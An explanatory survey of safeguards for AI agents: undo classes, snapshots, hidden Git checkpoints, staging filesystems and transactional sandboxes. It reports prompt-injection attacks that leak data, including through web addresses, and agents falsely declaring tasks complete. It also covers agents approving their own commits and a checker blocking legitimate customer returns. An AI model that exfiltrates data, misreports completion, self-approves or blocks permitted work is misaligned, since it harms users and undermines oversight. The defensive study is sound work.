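Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. Of these, 949 contained malicious instructions planted for the agent to find, and the other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers replayed the runs to count how often a policy would have required approval, but the recordings continued regardless, so no attack was stopped.

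The policy included a guard that considers the agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. It does this because looking up a customer's record and opening a web page may each be harmless, but together they can leak the record.

Attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of them. The guard would have required approval before that call in all 29. A plain read/write rule, which requires approval for every change and never for a read, would have done so in 18.

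The guard caught the 11 extra cases only because it treated web reading as a possible leak. This precaution is reasonable because opening a web page sends its address to the site's owner, and an attacker can get the agent to put a secret in that address. But when Waghmare and Sufi treated web reading as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18 cases. A read/write rule with the same precaution might therefore have done as well.

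The classes did not reduce approval requests. In the ordinary runs, the guard would have triggered 1,904 requests and the read/write rule 1,895, or about 1.6 per run for each. Saving copies first removed only one of the guard's requests. The ordinary runs contained few file edits that a saved copy could undo, so copies might help more in other work, such as programming.

### Searching for an inverse before each call

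A harness could search for a way to undo each call at the time it is made, instead of looking up the call's class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built to do this for customer-service agents. The program uses a handwritten description of how the tools in one line of business relate to each other, and the current state of the database. When the agent proposes a change, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it and scores that sequence from 0 to 1.

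The score starts from a weight *w*, the description author's confidence that the reversal works. An exact inverse scores *w*. A change that is reversible only under a condition scores *w* if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* represents what is lost, such as a rebooking fee. Using up something irreplaceable or sending something to an outside party scores 0.

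A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if *w* is 0.95, a compensating action with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes, but one with a loss of 0.20 scores 0.76 and fails.

Kang and colleagues tested the program with six mostly small models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. In the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two that had scored highest without the program did worse with it. The retail results were poor, with one model's score falling from 0.455 to 0.213. The program blocked 150 of that model's attempts to return delivered goods and 103 of its attempts to exchange them, though many of the customers may simply have wanted to return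 something.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline description contains none, so the program refused almost every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, which included the search. The scores measure task completion, so they give no direct evidence that the program prevented harm. The program never carried out the reversals it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

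Checking the current state still has an advantage over assigning each action a fixed class. An order that is easy to cancel in the morning may be impossible to cancel once the van has left, and a program that reads the database can take that into account. Like the registry, though, this check depends on someone having described the tools correctly.

The retail results also suggest that refusing an irreversible action is the wrong response when a customer has asked for it. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for consent instead, but withheld its results because their surviving records conflicted.

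## Keeping earlier versions of files: copy-on-write and snapshots

A saved copy helps only if it was made before the mistake, and nobody knows beforehand which of an agent's many edits will go wrong. A harness therefore has to make copies constantly, which is practical only if each one takes little time and storage. The usual solution is copy-on-write, which stores changed data in a new place and leaves the old data intact.

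### How copy-on-write works

A filesystem divides a file into blocks, often of 4 KB each, and keeps a list of where they are. Suppose a file of notes fills four blocks, A, B, C and D. When its owner takes a snapshot, the filesystem records that the snapshot consists of those four blocks, without copying them. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a ZFS snapshot as a "zero-copy, metadata-only operation". Taking one is therefore fast even on a large disk.

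Now an agent changes a word in block B. The filesystem writes the changed block, B2, to a free place on the disk and updates the live file's list to A, B2, C and D. The snapshot's list stays the same. The disk holds five blocks, whereas a full copy of the file would have brought the total to eight.

If the agent changes the same word again, the filesystem writes B3 and can reuse B2's space, because no snapshot lists B2. If the owner had taken a second snapshot between the two edits, the filesystem would have to keep B2 as well, and the disk would hold six blocks. If the agent deletes the file, the filesystem frees only the blocks that no snapshot lists.

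### What snapshots cost on a 200 GB volume

A snapshot takes up more space as the live files change. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent fixing bugs altered about 0.005% of the total file data in an average step. On a volume with 200 GB of data, that would be 10 MB. Snapshots taken after each of 100 such steps would hold at most 1 GB of old data, compared with 20,000 GB for 100 full copies. The true figure would probably be lower, because an agent's edits don't grow with the size of the disk.

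Large changes cost much more:

| What happens after the snapshot | Old data that snapshots hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost none |
| 100 steps change 10 MB each, with a snapshot after every step | Up to 1 GB |
| The agent deletes a 50 GB folder | 50 GB |
| A program rewrites every file once | 200 GB |

In the last case, the volume needs room for 400 GB. Snapshots therefore use the most space after the kind of mistake they are meant to repair. If a cleanup rule deletes the oldest snapshots whenever space runs low, a big enough mistake can cause it to delete the ones needed for the repair.

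### Git and hidden Git repositories

Programmers already keep earlier versions in Git, and for many coding tasks that is enough. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested whether a new agent could take over a half-finished task. On the extract-elf task, agents that started from Git's record of the changes succeeded in all four attempts, while those that started from a snapshot of the whole machine often ran out of budget.

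Git does not track files outside the project. It also skips files that the programmer has set it to ignore, and Zhong and colleagues note that these are often the sensitive and the large ones. A deployer could try to make Git track everything the agent can reach, but Git would then have to scan all those folders for changes and store a separate copy of each changed file.

Some coding agents make their own copies instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints, and by default deletes them after about 30 days. It tracks only changes made by its file-editing tools. Rewinding to a checkpoint doesn't undo changes made by shell commands, except, according to Anthropic's developer guide, in files that an editing tool had already modified. It also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, the helpers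 an agent starts for part of a job.

Zhong and colleagues' list of Claude Code's built-in file tools includes tools to read, write and edit files but none to delete them. Deletions therefore go through the shell, which the checkpoints do not cover. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns readers that checkpointing is not a backup and tells them to set up Git before giving the agent more freedom.

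A hidden Git repository can record file changes that an agent's editing tools miss. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how the OpenDev agent adopted one. OpenDev first kept only an undo log, in which its tools saved a file's old contents before each edit so that an undo command could restore them. The log missed the side effects of shell commands, such as an installer rewriting a project's list of packages. OpenDev now also records the project folder in a separate Git repository at every step that modifies files, except for files that the project's own Git repository ignores.

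Google's *Checkpointing* describes a similar repository for Gemini CLI, and Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes one for Kiro's command-line agent. Gemini CLI takes a snapshot when the user approves a tool that modifies files. The feature is off by default, so a deployer can't assume that a recovery copy exists.

Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the guide to its Hermes Agent, describes several limits on the agent's checkpoints. The company leaves them off by default, reasoning that most users never roll back and the storage adds up. When they are on, Hermes skips files over 10 MB, folders with more than 50,000 files, and the contents of any Git repository inside another one. It drops the oldest snapshots when the store passes 500 MB. It takes a snapshot before its own file tools run and before shell commands on a fixed list, such as `rm` and `mv`. Running a Python program that deletes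 files isn't on that list, so Hermes can miss the deletion, just as a filter that reads commands can.

Hermes handles user edits well. It keeps a fingerprint of each file as the agent last wrote it. During a rollback, it skips any file that no longer matches, on the assumption that the user has since edited it, and lists the files it skipped.

These repositories are safer than the project's own Git history because they survive if an agent wipes the project folder. But Gemini CLI, OpenDev and Hermes all store theirs in the user's home folder, so an agent that deletes the home folder by mistake, as one did, also deletes the hidden repository.

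### Whole-filesystem snapshots and overlays

ZFS and Btrfs, a Linux filesystem that also uses copy-on-write, capture changes no matter which tool or program made them, including changes made by shell commands. But a full rollback also discards other people's work, and copying back single files works only if the owner knows which ones the agent damaged. Zhong and colleagues add that a ZFS rollback throws away the later versions, including the evidence of what went wrong. Both filesystems use their own disk formats, so a deployer whose files are on another filesystem has to move them first.

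An overlay filesystem keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files by putting a writable layer over a read-only base. When the agent edits a file, the overlay copies the file into the writable layer and applies the edit there. When the agent deletes a file, the overlay adds a marker to the writable layer that hides the original. The user can undo all the changes by discarding that layer.

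OverlayFS, the version built into Linux, has trouble with renames and long histories. Renaming a 10 GB video in the base copies all 10 GB into the upper layer, even though the video's contents haven't changed. A single layer holds only the combined result of all changes, so it can't be used to undo just the last command. Freezing the layer after each command and adding a new one solves this, but finding a file may then require searching the whole stack. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS got slower as layers accumulated and failed at about 50 snapshots, because the list of layers became too long for the command that sets them up.

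Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, object to overlays for another reason. Other programs can't see the agent's changes until the user commits them (makes them permanent), and the overlay can't undo them after that. A user who wants to work with the results therefore has to give up the ability to undo them, even though many mistakes are discovered only later.

The proposed "inverse overlay" changes the real files immediately and saves the old versions in a layer. Together, the layers form an undo log. Committing an operation only deletes its old versions, and the user can delay this for as long as there is disk space. Searches for files stay fast because the current versions are all in their normal places.

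Users could also undo one operation while keeping later ones, but this can cause conflicts. Suppose an agent installs a package, then installs a second package that depends on it. Undoing only the first installation breaks the second package. Version numbers can show that two operations changed the same file, but Gyawali and colleagues admit that dependencies like this one are harder to detect. Their paper is a design proposal without measurements. An inverse overlay also lets mistakes take effect immediately, so a coworker may act on a wrong file before anyone restores it.

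### YoloFS: staging every change

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes but avoids the costs of stacked layers. It sits on top of the existing filesystem, and the agent's commands can reach files only through it. The original files stay as they are until the user commits. YoloFS uses three records:

- The file store holds the contents of every file that the agent creates or changes, under a number instead of a name.
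- The override tree shows where the agent's version of each affected path is. A path can lead to a numbered file in the store, to a place in the original filesystem, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it. For all other paths, the agent gets the original file.
- The session journal lists every change to the override tree in order, along with what the path led to before.

Because names and contents are separate, a rename changes only the tree, however large the file is. Zhong and colleagues use six operations on a folder `a`, which contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`, to show how the records work.

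| Operation | What YoloFS does | Files the agent then sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty `a/x` | Creates staged file 1, which is empty, and points `a/x` to it | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write new text to `a/x` | Writes to staged file 1, with no new journal entry | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | Points `a/y` to nothing | `a/x`, `a/z` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Points `a/y` to staged file 1 and `a/x` to nothing | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` |
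| 5. Create the folder `c` | Creates staged item 2, an empty folder | `a/y`, `a/z`, and an empty `c` |
| 6. Move `a` to `c/b` | Points `c/b` to the original `a`, with the changes to `x` and `y` carried along | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` |

The original folder still contains `x`, `y` and `z`, unchanged. So the user can review the changes, a separate program replays the journal and works out the net effect: `a` has become `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` is different. If the user rejects the changes, YoloFS clears its records. If the user accepts them, the program applies them to the real files.

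YoloFS recognises requests that come from the agent's side and blocks any that try to commit changes or alter the rules on which files the agent may read. Unlike with the Git-based checkpoints, the agent therefore can't make its own mistake permanent.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If it takes one after operation 2 and the agent then edits `a/x` again, YoloFS writes the new contents to another numbered file and keeps staged file 1. This is copy-on-write for whole files rather than blocks, so a small edit to a huge file can still require copying the whole file. The agent can return to any marker, which Zhong and colleagues call "travel". Unlike a ZFS rollback, travel keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them if the return was a mistake.

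### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether agents would notice hidden damage. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as packaging a program, also deleted or overwrote files it shouldn't have touched. In some tasks the agent could have found the cause by reading a short script, while in others the cause was inside a compiled program.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it saw a list of changed files after every command. Although nobody had told it to look for damage, it noticed the problem and returned to an earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the packaging task, for example, it saw that the source folder, the readme and the licence had disappeared, returned to the earlier snapshot, and then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

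In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The changes remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but no real users took part to test whether they would. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected deletion much easier to notice than it would be among thousands of files. The results are good evidence that showing an agent the effects of its commands helps it catch mistakes, but the rate of 8 in 11 may not carry over to real projects.

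On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 without it. YoloFS never needed to ask permission inside the project folder, because the user could still reject any change later. Codex did equally well, with 100% success and 0.4 interruptions per task, by running commands in a restricted area and asking only when a command had to reach outside it. The YoloFS count includes permission requests but not the user's review before the commit, so it somewhat understates the user's work.

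In a test that set up, edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary filesystem, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

Gyawali and colleagues' objection to overlays also applies to YoloFS, which stops protecting a change once the user commits it. Someone who discovers a mistake a week later needs a separate copy to recover from. Since YoloFS works on top of an existing filesystem, a deployer could probably also take regular snapshots of that filesystem, using YoloFS to catch mistakes during a session and the snapshots to undo those found later.

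### Saving running programs as well

Restoring a file may not change the behavior of programs that are already running. A server that read its settings at startup keeps using them after someone restores an older version of the settings file. *Returning to Development States* shows how much this can matter on a task that involved a half-updated database. New agents failed all five attempts when they started from scratch, and all five when they had Git's record of the code changes. With a snapshot of the whole machine, including the database, they succeeded in four of five. Agents on a restored machine still had to work out what was left to do, and one started the server and declared the task complete without applying the remaining database change.

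DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues released in May 2026 and presented at a conference that November, saves files and processes together. After the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The two processes share memory until one changes it, which is copy-on-write applied to memory. At the same moment, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and adds a new one. It builds on OverlayFS but, unlike the ordinary version, can switch layers while files are open. To roll back, DeltaBox returns to the earlier layers and starts a new process from the frozen duplicate.

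DeltaBox takes a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds on average, and does so while the agent is waiting for the language model's next answer, so the agent loses no time. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if the frozen duplicate is no longer in memory and DeltaBox must use a copy on disk. In the same tests, E2B and CubeSandbox, which save an entire virtual machine, took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore one.

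Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox mainly for agents that try many solutions and back out of the bad ones, with about 28 rollbacks per run. A deployer who repairs an occasional mistake would hardly notice whether a rollback took two milliseconds or half a second. The time needed to take a snapshot matters more to such a deployer, because the harness takes one at every step, and E2B and CubeSandbox delayed the agent by about a second each time. However, DeltaBox saves the files in the task's repository but not those elsewhere on the virtual machine.

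Planarian (Guo et al., September 2026) saves all of an agent's files and processes. It runs the agent's commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. To take a snapshot, it waits for running tool calls to finish, pauses the container, takes a ZFS snapshot of the files and saves the memory that has changed since the last snapshot. The standard Linux tool for saving processes has to save all of the memory again after each rollback. Planarian avoids this, which keeps the overhead of repeated rollbacks low.

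Because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice, they recorded agents at work and replayed the same tool calls with and without snapshots. Planarian took a snapshot after every call and rolled back at the end. The table shows how much longer the work took than it did without snapshots.

| Work | Planarian | Full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks in a terminal | 1% | 20% |
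| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% | Not tested |

The full snapshots came from the container software's own feature, which saves the whole memory and all file changes each time. Guo and colleagues did not run these tasks on DeltaBox, so the figures don't show which of the two is faster. Planarian's overhead is low in large part because it works while the agent waits for the model, so a faster model would leave it less time and raise the overhead. Still, if saving everything after every tool call adds 1% to 3%, speed is no longer a good reason to let an agent work without snapshots.

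Agents can also use snapshots to do better work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 82 long engineering tasks and let some of them return to an earlier point when they got stuck, with a note on what had failed. These agents completed more tasks than agents that carried on from the damaged state or started over with notes. They also did better than agents that had a safety model check every action beforehand. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to build rollback into their products, apart from safety.

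### What file snapshots cannot restore

Once an agent has read a secret, restoring the files doesn't remove the secret from the conversation or from anywhere the agent has sent it. YoloFS therefore handles reads separately from writes. When a command tries to open a file the user hasn't made a decision about, YoloFS can pause the command and show the user the file's exact path. In Zhong and colleagues' example, a malicious script hidden in a package runs during a routine build and tries to read the user's private login key. The user can easily recognise and refuse this request.

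Snapshots also can't undo changes on other machines. AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder, and Zhuang and colleagues say it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Dong and colleagues point out that repeating a package download does no harm, but a write to a remote database needs the cooperation of the service that runs the database. NaSh would block network access unless the user allows it, which is a crude way to hold back external effects until someone has checked them.

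If a deployer restores only the local files, the result can be more confusing than the original mistake. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. Rolling the local files back to their state before the task would delete the report but leave every database change in place.

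## Holding changes back until a task is checked: transactional sandboxes

That mismatch arises because the report and the database records became final separately. Databases avoid similar problems with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. In a bank transfer, for example, one change takes $100 out of an account and another adds it to a second account. If both changes succeed, the database commits the transaction, making them final. If the second fails, the database aborts the transaction, which cancels every change in it, so no money disappears.

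Researchers extended this idea beyond databases long before AI agents existed. *Operating Systems Should Provide Transactions* (Porter, Roy and colleagues, 2008) presented a version of Linux in which a program's changes stayed hidden from the rest of the system until the program committed them. *User-level operating system transactions* (Spinellis, 2009) presented a way for ordinary users to group file operations and then commit them or abort them without a trace. A transactional sandbox applies the same idea to an agent, which works in an isolated space until its changes are all committed or all discarded.

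An all-or-nothing guarantee has to be weaker for agents, because they also act on systems that don't support transactions. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) requires that a task's effects become visible only if every necessary step and check succeeds. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the effects it can recover. This definition guarantees nothing about effects that can't be recovered, so a sandbox needs some way to stop them from happening too early.

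### One command at a time

One of the simplest designs treats every command as its own transaction. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, December 2025) describes a sandbox that runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly and blocks known destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`. Before any other command, such as a package installation, it copies the workspace. It restores the copy if the command reports failure and discards it if the command reports success.

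In Yan's tests, the sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands and rolled back all 20 failures. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports this as an overhead of 14.5%, but the increase from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds is about 39%. Most of the delay came from copying the 250 MB workspace in full, so copy-on-write could probably remove much of it.

A more serious weakness is that the sandbox rolls back changes only when a command fails. A command that deletes the wrong folder normally reports success, so the sandbox discards the only remaining copy. Several of the losses described earlier came from commands that worked as designed, and this rule would not have caught them.

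Yan also admits that restoring files cannot undo a request already sent to a web service. If an agent rents a cloud server and then fails a later check, a person or program still has to tell the cloud provider to shut the server down.

### A log, a summary and a message

Some mistakes don't show up in any single command, even if a person reads every one. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads application logs that contain an API key, summarises the errors, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message to the team's Slack channel. Each call is reasonable, because the agent needs the logs and the team needs to know what went wrong. But if the key ends up in the summary, the message would expose it to everyone in the channel.

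Approving each call separately doesn't help much here. When a person approves reading the logs, they don't know what the agent will send later. Whoever approves the message may not know that part of it came from a secret. A filter on outgoing text can recognise the key in its original form but may miss it if the agent has encoded or reworded it.

Cordon, a research prototype from June 2026, checks the task as a whole. It intercepts each tool call before the call runs and attaches it to the current task.

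| The agent's step | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Reads the logs | Lets the agent read them and records that the result contains a secret |
| Summarises the errors | Records that the summary came from the logs |
| Writes the note | Puts it in a shadow copy of the workspace, which the agent sees but nobody else does |
| Sends the Slack message | Puts it in an outbox, along with its destination and a record of what it came from |
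| Finishes | Checks the files, the outbox and the record of origins together, then commits or aborts |

If Cordon commits, the note appears in the real workspace and the message goes out. If it aborts, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the message. It can also hold one message for a person to approve. That approval covers only the stated action and destination, and it expires.

The record of origins exposes the leak by linking the logs to the summary and the summary to the message. One of Cordon's rules forbids any such chain from a secret to a destination that lacks permission to receive it, and the chain remains even if the exact text of the key is gone. The drawback is that Cordon would presumably also stop a summary that had safely left the key out, unless the deployer had authorised the channel.

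This works only for actions that pass through Cordon. PocketOS's agent deleted the database by running `curl`, and a system that monitors only named tools would have missed that command. Cordon blocks network access for shell commands by default. When access is enabled, Cordon routes requests through a proxy that allows only listed hosts, so the agent's request would probably have failed unless Railway was on the list.

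### The condition for a commit

Chen and colleagues state the condition for a commit as a formula:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*T* is the transaction, *E* is the set of external effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. *C*ₜ stands for the constraints at that moment, which are the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. Cordon may commit a task only if the task satisfies those constraints, every external effect is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every local change.

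The arrow means "only if", so a task that meets all three conditions may still be a mistake. For example, a message with the wrong meeting time is unlikely to break any policy. But the second and third conditions ensure that when a check fails, there is still time to stop the task's changes from taking effect. If a plugin had already sent the message by itself, Cordon could only record that it was sent, so it rejects tools that can't describe their effects, or records them as violations.

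The commit has two parts because Cordon can apply all the local file changes together but can't do the same with messages to different services. It first logs every planned action, so that after a crash it can either finish the file changes or roll them back. If it crashes while sending a message, it may be unclear whether the message was sent. Cordon then resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the decision to a person, because repeating a payment, for example, could do more harm than delaying it.

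### Cordon on 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which the agent would do something harmful, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, a forbidden action took effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

In one case, the agent ran a helper command that also added data to a configuration file for remote logins. Nothing in the request looked suspicious, but Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy, detected which file had changed and blocked the commit. In another, a cleanup command stayed within the allowed folder but deleted more files than the policy permitted.

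The comparison with existing defences is less informative than it looks. The 45 cases combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, and each defence was tested only on its own five cases. The figure of 14 is therefore a total across separate defences. It does not measure how well any one defence works, or how well several work together, which is how a careful deployer would use them.

Chen and colleagues also built the test set themselves, and Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation. Such a test can show that the software enforces its rules and that checks on single calls miss some harmful tasks, but not how common those tasks are in real work or how Cordon would handle a danger its designers didn't foresee. Even if the 45 cases were a random sample of real dangers, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 8%.

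Cordon did not make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon. These scores measure only whether the agent completed the task, not how often Cordon would interrupt a user unnecessarily.

In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo the damage, and the work could continue correctly every time. Resetting the project with Git and removing untracked files worked in only 12 trials, because Git did not restore changed file permissions. Git's simpler restore command left stray files behind and failed in all 15. But Cordon does much of its work before the rollback, and the whole cycle of failing, rolling back and checking took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111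 for the Git methods. It also copies the whole workspace before running a command, so large projects would take longer.

### Atomix: holding back only what nobody can undo

Cordon holds back every external effect. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, hold back only some of them, so that the agent can get real answers from outside services while it works. For each tool, a programmer writes a small adapter that assigns its effects to a class:

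- Atomix runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the transaction aborts.
- It postpones actions that can wait, such as some local file writes, until the commit.
- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, until the commit, and meanwhile tells the agent only that the request is in a queue.

Suppose an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car for a holiday. Atomix lets all three requests through because the agent can cancel them, and the agent receives the real confirmations. The agent then writes an email telling the traveller that everything is booked, but Atomix holds the email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and the hotel and car company have seen bookings that were later cancelled.

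*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) says compensation is useful but weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures. Mohammadi and colleagues' tests support this for messages. They set up 500 runs in which the agent tried to send a message and the task then failed or was no longer wanted, so the message should not have gone out.

| Method | Wrong messages sent, out of 500 |
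|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

In a matching set of runs where the message was valid, every standard method also delivered all 500 messages. Two older techniques also let no wrong messages through, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

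The last row matters most to a deployer. Atomix's safety depends on classing each tool correctly, and the tool registry described earlier shows how uncertain such classes can be. A deployer who is unsure about a tool should probably class it as irreversible and accept the delay. Atomix also covers only calls that go through its adapters, so the deployer has to separately close other routes, such as a shell with network access.

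### Tasks that depend on a reply

Holding a message back also delays the reply. Suppose an agent has to ask a supplier for a price and order if it is below $500. While the question sits in an outbox, the agent can't learn the price. It can stop, or guess the price and base the rest of the task on that guess.

The deployer can split the task by committing the question first and starting a new transaction when the reply arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues leave this choice to whoever connects Atomix to the agent, but suggest that each transaction contain the smallest group of actions whose effects must become final together. Splitting gives up some protection, because aborting the second transaction doesn't take back the question. This hardly matters for a price enquiry, but it matters more if the agent needs a payment receipt to continue, since someone then has to approve the payment without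 seeing the rest of the task. Negotiations and customer support consist largely of exchanges in which the agent needs a reply to continue, so they probably gain the least from an outbox.

Releasing several held effects can also go wrong. Atomix sends them one after another, so if the second fails permanently, the first has already gone out. Atomix then stops and gives the operator a record of what was sent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) adds that effects can be released in the wrong order. For example, an agent may mean to correct a shop's price list and then announce it to customers. If the announcement goes out first, customers may see the old prices before the agent corrects them.

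### Real files that change in the meantime

Other people may change the original files while the agent works on its copy. Suppose the agent copies a budget at 9:00, a colleague corrects a figure in the original at 9:30, and the agent commits its changes at 10:00. If the sandbox replaces the original with the agent's copy, it erases the colleague's correction.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) avoids the conflict by freezing the originals while agents work on separate branches. The system accepts the first branch to commit and invalidates the rest. This suits an agent that tries several solutions for a few minutes, but not a task that would lock a shared office budget all morning while other people need to edit it.

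Most other designs let the originals change and check for conflicts at commit. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system that keeps a fingerprint of the version each change was based on. If the accepted file no longer matches the fingerprint, the system marks the change as stale and leaves it for the agent or a reviewer to resolve. Atomix aborts and retries a transaction if another transaction has changed something the first one read.

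*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that tries to merge the agent's changes with any others made to the same file. It compares the original file, the current file and the agent's version. It keeps both sets of changes if they affect different lines, but if they affect the same lines in incompatible ways, it cancels the whole commit and reports those lines.

Changes to different lines can still clash. For example, one agent may rename a function on line 1 while another adds a call to the old name on line 40. Aegis OS can run a test on the merged code before committing it. In Zhao's trials, it caught all 10 conflicts on the same lines and all 10 on different lines. Compilers can find such errors in code, but most budgets and contracts have no comparable tool, so people would have to check those merges themselves.

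### A review too large to read

Asking for approval once at the end of a task interrupts the user less often than asking before every change. Zhao ran 50 scripted coding tasks with 30 tool calls each. Asking before every change produced 860 prompts, while asking once per task produced 50. With a one-hour lease, which approves all commits during that hour, one prompt covered all 50 tasks. Using records of 52 real sessions, Zhao also found that a list of pre-approved commands would have led to 8,016 prompts, compared with 315 for Aegis OS with leases.

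Zhao estimates that asking once per task would cut the user's waiting time from 72 minutes to 4. This assumes five seconds per prompt in both cases, although the prompt at the end replaces about 17 smaller ones. Five seconds is too short to review a whole coding task properly, so users would either take longer and save less time, or approve the work without properly checking it. They would probably do the latter, since Claude Code's users already approve nearly all of its permission prompts, which cover much less.

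A lease removes most of the review. In Zhao's experiment, 49 of the 50 commits reached the real files without a prompt, though the sandbox still checked them for conflicts.

Automatic checks can reduce how much a person has to read. Even during a lease, Aegis OS prompts separately about changes to files that can run code later, such as build scripts. Cordon's limit on mass deletions is a similar check. The deployer could also have the reviewer spend their limited attention on the outbox first, because a snapshot can restore a bad file next week but can't recall a bad email.

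### Who should be able to commit

The agent should not approve its own work. Agents often don't notice the damage they do, so they may approve their own mistakes. YoloFS already prevents the agent from committing changes.

This separation is easy to lose by accident. In Aegis OS, the tools for approving a commit and granting a lease are on the same server as the agent's other tools. Zhao's installer sets Google's Antigravity agent to ask the user before running the approval and lease tools. If the user turned off these prompts to save time, the agent could probably approve its own commits.

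The harness can reasonably commit changes by itself when they pass the deployer's checks and a tested recovery copy exists. If an effect can't be undone, whoever is responsible for the result should approve it first. In a shop, for example, the support manager might approve a message to all customers, and the finance department a large payment. The programmer who started the agent may not have the authority to approve either.

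An approval can also go out of date before the commit. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 5 of them, the approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. In the other 12, the agent did something the approval did not cover.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service recheck the approval when making a change. The agent can pass on a reference to an approval but can't create or alter one. In one experiment, agents based on three models fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results, but the owner had withdrawn permission in the meantime. A service that checked only whether the software was still the same published all 12 releases, while one that also checked the permission published none. When the agents had received no notice of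 the withdrawal, they responded in 11 of 12 cases by publishing to a test site, which their instructions allowed. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average.

The owner can therefore change their mind about a request only before it is sent. In the system that *AID-Guard* (2026) describes, withdrawing permission after a request has gone to an outside service blocks further requests but doesn't cancel that one.

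## Reversing changes in databases and outside services

How to reverse a change after it takes effect depends on who controls the system. A deployer can restore their own database to an earlier state because they hold its records. An airline controls its own database, so to reverse a booking, the deployer has to ask the airline to cancel it and accept any effects the cancellation doesn't undo.

### Undo logs

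An undo log holds the earlier values of whatever a program has changed. If an agent raises the price of a lamp in a shop's database from $20 to $25, the log keeps the $20 price so the database can restore it.

| Step | What the database does | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save | Writes the old value, $20, to the log | $20 |
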